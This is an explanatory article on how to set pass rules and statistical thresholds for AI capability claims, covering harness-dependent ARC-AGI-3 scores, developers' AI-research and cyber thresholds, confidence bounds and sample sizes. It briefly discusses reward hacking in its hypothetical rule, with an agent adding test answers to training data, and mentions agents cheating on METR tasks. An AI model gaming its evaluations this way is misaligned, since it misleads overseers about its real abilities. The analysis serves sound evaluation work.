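# Pass criteria and statistical thresholds for AI capability claims

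## What it means to claim a capability and to set a rule for it

An AI capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can or cannot do, such as that a model can find unknown flaws in software or that it cannot yet help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers make such claims when they release a model, and outside evaluators make them when they test one. When a claim is about whether a system has reached a stated level of ability, that level is called a capability milestone. Investors, regulators and safety teams act on capability claims, so it matters what evidence would settle them. A pass rule is a set of conditions, fixed before testing, under which a claim is accepted.

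### Scores, capabilities and milestones

A score is a number one system got on one set of tasks, run in one particular way. A capability is something the system can also do on tasks outside the test, and the score is meant to be evidence of it. A milestone claim adds that the capability is high enough to deserve a name, such as "expert level" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work). A reader can accept the score but doubt the capability, or accept both but reject the name.

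OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how far apart these can be. ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests of general intelligence, ran the model on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small game-like environments in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depended on the harness, the software that supplies a model with prompts, tools, memory and retries during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best result of 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with another. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the same effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

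TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still an enormous advance over Sol, but a smaller one than readers who saw only the headline number might think.

ARC Prize credited Astra with needing fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which exceeds human efficiency by the benchmark's own measure, but it stopped short of declaring AGI. The benchmark's environments have fixed mechanics and closed goals, unlike most of the world, and ARC Prize had warned at the benchmark's launch that a maximum score would not prove AGI. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company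 has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra fits the definition. OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in the launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", but this is not yet a pass rule because it doesn't specify which work counts, how much of it is "most", or which humans the system has to beat. Until someone specifies these, no test result could confirm or refute Brockman's belief.

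Part of the difficulty is that nobody observes a capability directly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. Astra had the same competence when it scored 62.7% as when it scored 99.9%. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) makes a related distinction between a criterion, such as accuracy at arithmetic, which a test can measure directly, and a construct, such as intelligence, which it cannot. Good arithmetic scores support the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but they give very little support to the claim that it is intelligent, however many arithmetic questions the test includes.

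Attempts to put a number on a vague ability are as old as the field. Alan Turing (1950) described the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He offered this forecast in place of the question of whether machines can think, which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

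### What a mistake costs

Any pass rule can accept a claim that is untrue (a false pass) or reject one that is true (a false fail). With a fixed amount of evidence, a stricter rule produces fewer false passes but more false fails. The right level of strictness therefore depends on what people will do with the verdict.

Take first the announcement of an achievement. If a developer says that its system does the work of an expert and the statement is untrue, customers buy the wrong thing, investors misprice the company and legislators prepare for the wrong problem. A false fail costs much less. The developer loses some credit for a while, and can come back with a better test. (This is a little too quick, since a government that waits for such announcements before it prepares would be late. But in the ordinary case the false pass is the expensive error.)

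When the claim is that a model has reached a dangerous capability, a pass triggers safeguards, as under the danger thresholds in large developers' safety policies. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, on preliminary evaluations, it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a cybersecurity threshold in its policy, and that it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI concluded from further tests that the model met the threshold. Two days later it released Astra with safeguards that included stricter internal isolation, encrypted copies of the model and monitoring of its full record of actions, as described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

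If the August suspicion had been wrong, OpenAI would have delayed the release and done some unnecessary engineering. If OpenAI had dismissed a correct suspicion, it would have released a model that could break into well-protected systems, using safeguards designed for a weaker model. The false fail is now the more serious error, so a developer may reasonably act on evidence that would be far too weak to support announcing the capability. With GPT-5, OpenAI turned on its safeguards for biological and chemical risks while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

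A developer gains when its model passes the test for an achievement claim and loses when its model passes a danger threshold. In both cases, the error that favors the developer does more harm to everyone else than the opposite error. That is a good reason to set the rule before the results are in and to have someone else check it.

Evaluators often deal with the reversal by asking whether the evidence supports a rule-out claim, which is a claim that the model lacks the dangerous capability or stays below the threshold. The dangerous mistake is then a false pass again, and whoever wants to do without safeguards has to supply the proof. When evaluators report that they "cannot rule it out", they mean that the rule-out claim failed.

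Pass rules can also certify a single research result, such as a new algorithm that an AI agent reports having found. A false pass leads other researchers to build on a mistake, while a false fail causes a real finding to be dismissed, and it is hard to say in general which is worse. Certification may also cover how the agent got the result. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Discovery Certification Protocol to address this.

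### The statistics behind a rule

Suppose a laboratory trains one model with its usual recipe and a second with a recipe that an AI agent modified. Both models answer the same 1,000 questions. The first gets 600 right and the second 640. How strong is the evidence that the agent helped?

The 1,000 questions are a sample from a much larger pool of similar questions, and most capability claims are about that pool. Miller (2024) bases the analysis in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* on this idea, treating a test's questions as random draws from an unseen population and asking how a model would do on average over all of it. The US standards institute NIST, in its *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation (2026), similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark even when the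 data are not enough to tell whether they differ across that universe.

The observed gain of 4 percentage points is a point estimate, the best single guess at the true gain. Another 1,000 questions would have produced a different estimate, and the standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies between samples. For a single model's proportion of right answers, *p*, on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 1.5 points for the second model. For the gain, it is better to work question by question, as Miller recommends, because both models answered the same questions and will tend to miss the same ones. Say the second model got 100 questions right that the first missed, and missed 60 that the first got right. Each question then contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the gain, and the standard error is √((0.16 − 0.04²)/1,000), or 1.26 points. Ignoring the pairing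 and treating the scores as two unrelated tests would have given a standard error of 2.17 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 1.5 to 6.5 points. Its two ends are the lower and upper confidence bounds. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true gain.

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap of 4 points or more, in either direction, if the agent's recipe made no difference. Here it is about 0.0015, or roughly once in 700 tests. Researchers compare the p-value with a significance level, which is the rate of false alarms they are willing to tolerate when there is no real difference. They choose this level beforehand and usually set it at 5%, so the gain here is highly significant. But the p-value is not the probability that the agent is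 useless, and it doesn't show whether the gain is big enough to be worth having. Suppose the laboratory had decided before the test that the smallest useful gain was 2 points. The lower bound of 1.5 is below that, so the data show that the agent very probably helped but leave open whether it helped enough.

A better agent would not necessarily have passed, because a test can return a fail even when the claim is true. The probability that it returns a pass when the claim is true is called its power. If the true gain is exactly 4 points, a test with 1,000 questions will put the lower bound above 2 only about 35% of the time, and the other 65% are false fails. Raising the power to 80% would take about 3,100 questions. Miller works through an easier case, in which 969 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models, at a 5% significance level and with plausible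 assumptions about how much scores vary. That case is easier because the difference only has to be distinguished from zero, which takes far less data than showing that it exceeds a margin.

These calculations mean little if the system, or the people adjusting it, have already seen the questions. Evaluators therefore use held-out tasks, which they keep from the system and from everyone who tuned it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guide, produced by government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, recommends splitting the material into separate sets: a handful of items to explore with, typically 70–80% of the total for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score alone. It lists failing to keep these sets apart among the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. NIST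 goes further with a programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

A larger sample also doesn't correct for the effect of the harness. The standard error covers only the chance variation in which questions are drawn, and that variation didn't cause Astra's jump from 62.7% to 99.9%. The same applies to the budget, meaning how much text the model is allowed to process and produce. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a tenfold larger budget improved performance by up to 59%, with results still climbing at the largest budget tried. A score from such a test is only a lower limit on what the system can do. That is tolerable for an achievement claim, since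 the developer is merely underselling its product, but it can be a serious problem for a danger threshold, because a poor harness can make a dangerous model look safe.

### A hypothetical rule

Consider a rule for the kind of agent in the example. Someone claims that the agent improves the training of other models, and the claim passes if

- (a) the lower confidence bound on its held-out gain is at least 2 percentage points,
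- (b) its cheating rate is shown to be below 1%, and
- (c) two of three blinded experts accept the work.

The numbers are invented, and no developer or evaluator uses this rule. All three conditions have to hold.

The held-out gain in (a) is the difference in score, on held-out tasks, between models trained with the agent's changes and models trained without them. Cheating in (b), also called reward hacking, means getting credit by exploiting the task or its scoring instead of doing the task as intended. For example, an agent that added the test answers to the training data would produce a large gain. The word "shown" matters because an agent that never cheats in 20 runs has an observed rate of zero, but its true rate could still be above 10%. The experts in (c) are blinded, meaning they do not know whether the agent or a person produced the work they are judging. Their role is to catch problems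 that the first two conditions miss, such as a real gain that comes from a trick that can't be reused.

The agent in the example fails (a) because its lower bound is 1.5 points, regardless of the results under (b) and (c). But failing (a) doesn't show that the agent is harmless. A safety team worried about agents that speed up AI development might want to rule out a gain of 2 points or more, which would require an upper bound below 2, and the agent's upper bound is 6.5. The 1,000 answers therefore provide too little evidence to justify either the announcement or leaving the safeguards off.

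## Turning a described capability into a number to pass

A pass rule turns a description such as "the model greatly speeds up AI research" into a numerical threshold on a test. Writing one requires four decisions: how to define the capability, what to measure as evidence of it, how high the measurement has to be, and how to run the test. Changing any one of these can change whether the same model passes.

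AI that speeds up AI research illustrates these steps well. Three leading developers have each written a threshold for it, and a group of researchers has tried to turn all three into one number.

### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy that describes dangerous capabilities and commits the company to safeguards when a model has them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the policies' passages on AI research. Anthropic's comes from version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026, but the changes Anthropic (2026) lists concern chemical and biological weapons, the timing of risk updates and minor terminology. Google DeepMind's comes from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated September 2025. OpenAI's comes from version 2 of its *Preparedness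 Framework* (2025), which has a lower level, High, and an upper level, Critical. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would develop the framework further, but it was still applying both levels in November.

| Threshold | What has to improve | Compared with | By how much | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" | The rate expected without significant AI contributions to the research | Double | Two years' progress in one year |
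| OpenAI, Critical | The time needed for a "generational model improvement" | Equivalent progress in 2024 | One fifth of the time | "Several months" |
| OpenAI, High | The output of OpenAI's researchers | The same researchers in 2024 | As if each had gained a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress | "Historical rates" | "Substantially accelerating" | Not stated |

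The baselines differ more than the table shows. OpenAI's baseline is a fixed past year, which people can look up. Anthropic's baseline is how fast progress would be now if AI contributed little to the research, which nobody can observe once all the researchers have adopted the tools. Anthropic also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power. Google DeepMind's wording is compatible with almost any number, so two people who agreed on all the data could still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

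Anthropic had to clarify its wording within six weeks. Version 3.0, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In Version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning. The two can differ widely, because researchers who are twice as productive may still have to wait for the same computers to finish the same experiments. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and methods that are three times more efficient, so effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two normal years of growth into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

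OpenAI's High level is closer to the meaning that Anthropic rejected. It concerns how much a model helps researchers, regardless of the effect on the pace of progress. One could in principle test this by giving some researchers the model and others a human assistant, then comparing what they produce, though a company seems very unlikely to assign hundreds of engineers to such an experiment. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High level and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, does not (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The framework calls for stronger security controls at High and, at Critical, for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

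There are two ways to reach Critical. OpenAI calls the one in the table a lagging indicator because it can be met only after months of unusually fast progress. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which evaluators could in principle test for before any acceleration shows, if they knew what to test. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the lagging indicator isn't measurable either. OpenAI has not said what counts as a generational improvement, how to compare one pair of models with another, or how many months "several" means. Its one example, the step from its model o1 to o3 in four weeks, clarifies the time a little but not the size of the step.

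OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" on automated tests in advance, but an internal group decides the outcome through a holistic judgement of all the evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that a low score on some tests helps to rule a capability out, but a high score does not establish it. A chemistry quiz might be like this, since a model that fails it is unlikely to be much use to someone making a weapon, but a model that passes might still be useless in a laboratory.

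### One rule for all three companies

Anterola and colleagues propose a rule that all three companies could accept based on what they have already written. A model crosses the threshold if it makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. The factor of five comes from OpenAI, and the three months are an interpretation of "several".

They chose three months because it reconciles OpenAI's figure with Anthropic's. A year at twice the normal rate yields one extra year of progress. Three months at five times the normal rate yield 15 months of progress, which is also one year more than normal. The figures match whether capability grows linearly or exponentially, provided that both companies have the same baseline and only the extra progress is counted.

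The two thresholds aren't equivalent, even though their totals match. If progress runs at five times trend for three months and then returns to trend, the year contains two years' worth of progress, so it also meets Anthropic's threshold. But if progress runs at exactly twice trend for a decade, the world gains ten extra years of progress without ever meeting the fivefold rule. Anterola and colleagues intend the rule as a minimum that commits nobody to more than they have already accepted, and it works as one. A company that replaced Anthropic's threshold with it, however, would lose the protection against a steady doubling, which seems a much more likely way for progress to speed up than a sudden fivefold jump.

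To apply the rule one needs a capability score *C* for each model. The rate of progress between an earlier and a later model from the same company is then

*r* = (*C*<sub>later</sub> − *C*<sub>earlier</sub>) / (*t*<sub>later</sub> − *t*<sub>earlier</sub>),

where *t* is the release date. The company has crossed the threshold if *r* is at least five times the baseline rate *r*₀ and the two models are at least three months apart. When a company releases models more often than that, the evaluator goes back to the most recent predecessor that is at least three months older. Only models that beat all of the company's earlier scores count. The baseline has to come from a fixed period, because a baseline that was updated every year would rise along with the acceleration and might hide it.

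### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the case of Claude Mythos

For the score, Anterola and colleagues chose the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI built by combining many benchmarks into one number. Single benchmarks are bad at tracking progress over years. A test that was hard in 2023 is useless once every new model gets nearly everything right, and a test that is hard today would have given every model of 2023 a zero. The ECI gets round this by estimating how difficult each benchmark is at the same time as it estimates how capable each model is. Roughly, it assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

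1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. Since some models have taken both old and new benchmarks, the fit can place all of them on one scale, including pairs that never took the same test.

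The worked example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's own version of the index gave it 161. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 152 but was only 61 days older, so the rule goes back to Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 and was 134 days older. That makes

*r* = (161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.58 points a year.

For the baseline, Anterola and colleagues took the slope between Claude 3 Opus (122) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (138), released 357 days apart:

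*r*₀ = (138 − 122) / 357 × 365 = 16.36 points a year.

The ratio is 2.66, well short of five. It would be 3.29 if we ignored the three-month condition and used Opus 4.6 as the predecessor. Mythos would have had to score about 175 to cross the threshold.

Both gains are 16 points, so the calculation compares the 357 days Anthropic took for the first with the 134 days it took for the second, a ratio of about 2.7. That is a striking acceleration, but it rests on four scores that Anterola and colleagues read off a PDF and warn are imprecise. If each score could be off by one point, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2.1 to 3.4. This range leaves out the uncertainty in the index itself and the choice of which two models represent the trend, so it isn't a confidence interval. The proposal describes fitting a line through a company's scores over several years, or over 2024, but the example uses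 only two models, the later of which came out in 2025. These scores also aren't comparable with Epoch's public ones, because Anthropic used a different selection of benchmarks.

Still, everything in that range is above two and well below five, so whether Mythos passes depends on whether the rule requires double the trend or five times the trend. Under a rule requiring double, a score of 157 would have been enough and Mythos would have passed. That would not by itself mean that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, which concerns a full year of progress and depends on how much of the gain came from automated research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, has studied the company with this question in mind, and a later section covers its findings.

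The rule says that a model must cause the acceleration, but the formula doesn't check the cause. Anterola and colleagues suggest looking for other explanations, such as a sudden increase in computing power, but also argue that unusually fast progress is worrying whatever its origin, because defences against misuse have less time to catch up. The formula also measures only past progress. Mythos was not available to help with the research that produced it, so any speed-up it brings can show only in its successors. A company could also stay under the threshold by delaying a release, since a longer gap lowers the rate. Outside auditors might then need access to unreleased models.

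### Whether a point is always worth the same

Dividing one rate by another makes sense only if a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. This is true of kilometres but much less clear for ECI points. Epoch set the scale by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150, and the even spacing between other models comes from the S-shaped curve that the index assumes. Someone could stretch the upper part of the scale, bend the curve to match, and predict the same benchmark scores.

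This matters for the Mythos ratio because the two 16-point gains are at different points on the scale, one from 122 to 138 and the other from 145 to 161. Suppose that, with the same benchmark results, what a system can do doubles with every 10 points. The second gain, which starts 23 points higher, would then be about 4.9 times as large as the first, and the ratio would be 13 instead of 2.66, well above the fivefold threshold. Taking the logarithm of the same scores would instead lower the ratio to about 2.3.

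The best defence of the index is that its scores have risen almost linearly over time. A normal year's gain can therefore serve as a unit of progress, and Mythos's 16 points equal almost exactly one year at the baseline rate. Anterola and colleagues also cite evidence from the index's developers that the slope changes little when they swap the benchmarks. I don't think this solves the problem, though, because no model in the baseline period scored above 138, so we have to assume that the trend would have stayed linear up to Mythos's score.

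OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* has since proposed a different measure, basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. The unit is clear, but equal steps are again a problem, because there is no reason to expect a fall from 8 to 7 to add the same abilities as a fall from 3 to 2.

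### Time horizons

A measure in hours of human work avoids some of this. METR takes software tasks that people have done against the clock, lets an AI agent attempt them, and records which ones it completes. Agents usually manage short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time *t* grows:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)</sup>).

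Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the fitted chance of success is one half, and *b* is how steeply that chance falls each time the task length doubles. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, so an agent with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes. It will fail half of the tasks of that length.

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most work, and METR also reports the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. Both numbers come from the same curve, but the gap between them depends on *b*, so the choice of success rate can change which model is ahead. In METR's estimates from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 2 hours 42 minutes. At 80%, the horizons were 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Opus 4.5 has the flatter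 curve, meaning that it did better on long tasks than its results on short ones would suggest. Under a pass threshold of four hours at 50%, only Opus 4.5 would have passed, while under a threshold of half an hour at 80%, only GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have.

The success rate to require depends on the claim. A company that wants to hand over work without checking it should look for 80% or 99%. A method that works half the time may be enough for someone trying to break into a computer system, because they can try again.

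*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes to replace OpenAI's wording with a time horizon: development should halt when the 50% horizon passes two months, as measured by an independent body. This is far more definite than "several months" of "generational" improvement. It would also need a test that can measure two months, which is roughly 330 working hours. In February 2026 METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was so wide because the agent completed nearly everything METR had, and only failures on longer tasks can show where the curve comes down. By May, according to Anterola and colleagues, METR's collection contained only a few tasks that leading models could not complete, which is why they preferred the ECI. (Agents that cheat on the tasks distort the horizon as well,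 which belongs with the limits on cheating.)

A measure can thus be clear and well understood but leave little room for higher scores. Anterola and colleagues apply three criteria from earlier work on risk modelling: leading models should not already be near the top of the scale, other groups should have confirmed the results, and the score should be relevant to the actual harm. They reject Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, because models already solve about 93% of it. For biological weapons, they find no measure that meets the criteria and also covers every stage from planning to release, so they decline to set a number. This seems right, because the three companies' wording for the lower biological threshold is already quite similar, and a number attached to an inadequate test would make that agreement look more solid than it is.

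### A threshold that one success can cross

Once there is a measure, someone has to choose the passing level. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues are satisfied with a simulated company network called The Last Ones as the measure. The UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test AI agents. An attack on the network takes 32 steps from first access to full control. No model before April 2026 had completed all 32. GPT-5.5 then completed the attack in 2 of 10 trials, and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

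Under the lowest of their proposed cyber thresholds, which they call a floor, a model triggers extra safeguards when the lower confidence bound on its completion rate is above zero. The test uses a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), a fixed harness, and a number of trials registered beforehand. They considered a level such as 5% but chose zero, because a change from no completions to some is easier to justify as a threshold than 5% rather than 4% or 10%.

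They use the Clopper–Pearson or "exact" bound, a standard one for counts of successes. Its lower end is the smallest true rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would still turn up 2.5% of the time. For 2 successes in 10 the interval runs from about 3% to 56%. For 1 success in *n* trials the lower end is

1 − 0.975<sup>1/*n*</sup>,

which is about 0.25% when *n* is 10 and 0.025% when *n* is 100. It is never zero. A single success, in however many trials, proves that the true rate is above zero, so the rule amounts to "the model completed the attack at least once". The confidence bound was meant to stop the verdict from turning on one noisy trial, and it cannot do that here.

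The verdict depends instead on how many trials the evaluator runs. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 trials, and a 92% chance in 50. If its true rate is 1%, the chances are about 10% and 39%. Registering the number of trials beforehand stops an evaluator from continuing until the model succeeds, or from stopping early because it hasn't. But a developer, who would usually prefer not to trigger the safeguards, could still register a small number, so the rule should fix the number of trials, or at least a minimum.

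A small number of trials is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6, which had no completions in 10 trials, as having a success rate below 5%. By the exact method, 10 failures are compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. The upper bound would fall below 5% only after 72 failures in a row.

If the lower bound had to exceed 5% rather than zero, a model would need 3 successes in 10. Of the two models that crossed, Mythos Preview would still trigger the safeguards and GPT-5.5 would not, yet OpenAI had placed GPT-5.5 at its own High level for cybersecurity. Missing the capability is the worse mistake for a danger threshold, so there is a good case for a rule that one success can trigger. It is better to state such a rule directly, as "at least one completion in 50 trials". That wording is easier to understand than a condition on an exact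 bound, and readers are less likely to mistake it for evidence that the model succeeds often.

Under the proposed floor, both models would have triggered extra safeguards when they came out. OpenAI's High level did trigger new safeguards for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview triggered nothing under it despite completing the attack more often. The floor is less informative about later models such as Astra, which OpenAI rates at Critical. Anterola and colleagues also propose higher thresholds for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into well-defended systems.

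A threshold is also hard to apply when a score lands just below it. Anthropic ran trials in which experts planned biological work with and without a model's help, and decided in advance to treat a twofold improvement as a warning sign. The improvement was 1.82-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Claude Opus 4.5. Both figures are below the threshold, but Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals. With an estimate of 1.97, only an exceptionally precise trial could rule out a twofold improvement.

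### Fixing the conditions of the test

Suppose that a developer and its critics agree that a model passes if it scores at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on another, so it would fail on the first and pass on the second. If the rule names only the benchmark and the score, whoever picks the harness decides whether the model passes.

The choice of harness to name in the rule also depends on the claim. A claim about what customers will get should be tested with the product's harness, and a danger threshold should be tested with the strongest harness available, since an attacker won't settle for a weak one. OpenAI's framework accordingly calls for testing with the most capable settings, the best existing supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses.

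Measuring a rate of progress requires testing the old and new models with the same harness. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses, would make progress look 1.7 times as fast as it does when both models use the standard harness. But keeping an old harness forever may hide abilities that newer models have and older ones lacked. It is safer to rerun the older models whenever the harness changes, although this costs money and may change the baseline.

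The budget needs a fixed value for the same reason. A model that fails all 10 trials on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens might complete the attack with more, so a claim that it cannot complete the attack applies only to that budget. As the price of running models falls, an attacker can afford more tokens than the test allowed, and a budget that was generous when the rule was written may be too small a year later.

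A rule has to fix the number of attempts for both the evaluator and the system. GPT-5.5's 2 completions in 10 suggest a success rate of about 20% for one attempt. At that rate, a system given ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The 89% figure is relevant when an attacker can retry without being noticed, and the 20% figure when a company's network shuts out an intruder after the first failed attempt. The rule therefore has to specify how many attempts make up one trial, and whether the score is the average attempt, the best one or the last.

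## Testing whether a gain on held-out tasks is real

Condition (a) of the hypothetical rule requires a held-out gain whose lower confidence bound is at least 2 percentage points. Suppose an old and a new system each attempt the same 400 held-out tasks once. The old system solves 248 (62%) and the new one solves 268 (67%). An evaluator has to decide whether the 5-point gain is real and whether it is big enough.

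### The paired test

Both systems solve 218 of the tasks and both fail 102. Those 320 tasks give no information about which system is better, so the evidence comes from the other 80. The new system alone solves 50 of these and the old system alone solves 30. Score the tasks +1, −1 or 0, as in the earlier example. With *b* for the number of +1s, *c* for the number of −1s and *n* for the number of tasks, the paired standard error is

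SE = √{[(*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²] / *n*} = √[(0.20 − 0.05²)/400] ≈ 2.2 points.

The observed gain is 2.25 standard errors above zero. If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a gain at least this large about 1.2% of the time. This one-sided p-value of 0.012 counts only results in the new system's favour, which suits a pass rule because a system that got worse fails anyway. The evaluator has to choose the direction before seeing the results. Someone who chooses it afterwards has in effect run two tests and should report 0.024.

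This can be checked without assuming a bell curve. If the systems were equally good, each of the 80 tasks on which they differ would be like the toss of a fair coin, and 80 tosses give 50 or more heads about 1.6% of the time. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass/fail results, uses this idea. Its "mid-p" version counts only half the probability of getting exactly 50 heads and gives 1.3%, very close to the bell-curve result.

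An evaluator who has only the two overall scores can't do any of this and has to treat them as coming from unrelated tests. The standard error is then

√(0.62 × 0.38/400 + 0.67 × 0.33/400) ≈ 3.4 points,

and the p-value is about 0.07. The same gain on the same tasks now misses significance at the 5% level. To reach the paired precision with unrelated tests, the evaluator would need about 925 tasks for each system. A developer who publishes only overall scores therefore withholds much of the evidence for its own claim.

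### "Greater than zero" and "at least 2 points"

The 95% one-sided lower bound is 1.645 standard errors below the estimate, at about 1.3 points. The gain is significant, but the system fails condition (a), which requires 2. (The earlier example with 1,000 questions used the lower end of a two-sided interval, which is stricter. Its one-sided bound would have been 1.93, still a fail. A rule has to state which bound it means.)

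Significance concerns the hypothesis that the true gain is zero or less, whereas the rule concerns whether it is below the smallest useful gain, here 2 points. The test for the rule therefore measures the observed gain of 5 points from 2 instead of from zero. With a standard error of 2.2 points, the distance is (5 − 2)/2.2, or about 1.35 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.09. A system whose true gain was exactly 2 points would show a gain of 5 or more in about one test in eleven.

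A rule that requires the lower confidence bound on the gain to be at least 2 points will pass a system whose true gain is just under 2 points about 5% of the time, whether the test has 400 tasks or 10,000. The first gate of the Discovery Certification Protocol, by Ning and colleagues, has this form. A weaker rule accepts any gain that is significantly above zero and has an estimate of at least 2 points. It would pass the same system about 23% of the time on 400 tasks and nearly half the time on 10,000, because almost any gain is significant on the larger test and the result then depends on whether the estimate falls above or below 2.

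Larger tests also make smaller gains statistically significant without making them more useful. With 10,000 tasks and the same rate of disagreement between the systems, a 1-point gain would have about the same p-value as the 5-point gain here. A significance test therefore can't determine the smallest useful gain. For an agent that improves training, that might be the gain that would repay the cost of running the agent, or the gain an engineer could get by spending the same money on ordinary tuning.

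The distinction matters just as much for claims that rule out a gain. The unpaired analysis above found no significant difference, but its data are compatible with a gain of more than 8 points, so it does not show that the new system is no better. A NIST technical note on comparing measuring instruments treats testing for a difference and testing for equivalence as separate procedures for separate purposes. A non-significant result does not rule out a gain of 2 points, and anyone can get a non-significant result by running a very small test.

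### How many tasks the test needs

A false fail is likely with only 400 tasks. If the new system's true gain is 5 points, the measured gain will be significantly greater than zero about 73% of the time, but the lower bound will reach 2 points only about 38% of the time.

The number of tasks for a chosen power follows from two requirements. Write σ for the standard deviation of the task-by-task scores, so that the standard error is σ/√*n*. To pass, the observed gain has to exceed the smallest useful gain δ by 1.645 standard errors. If the true gain is Δ, the observed gain will be higher than Δ minus 0.842 standard errors in 80% of tests. The power is therefore 80% when these two values coincide:

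δ + 1.645 σ/√*n* = Δ − 0.842 σ/√*n*,

which gives

*n* = [(1.645 + 0.842) σ / (Δ − δ)]².

In the example, σ² is 0.1975. Showing that a true gain of 5 points is above zero takes about 490 tasks, and showing that it is at least 2 points takes about 1,360. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives 90% power and raises the 1,360 to about 1,880. The table gives the number of tasks needed for 80% power when the systems differ on 20% of tasks.

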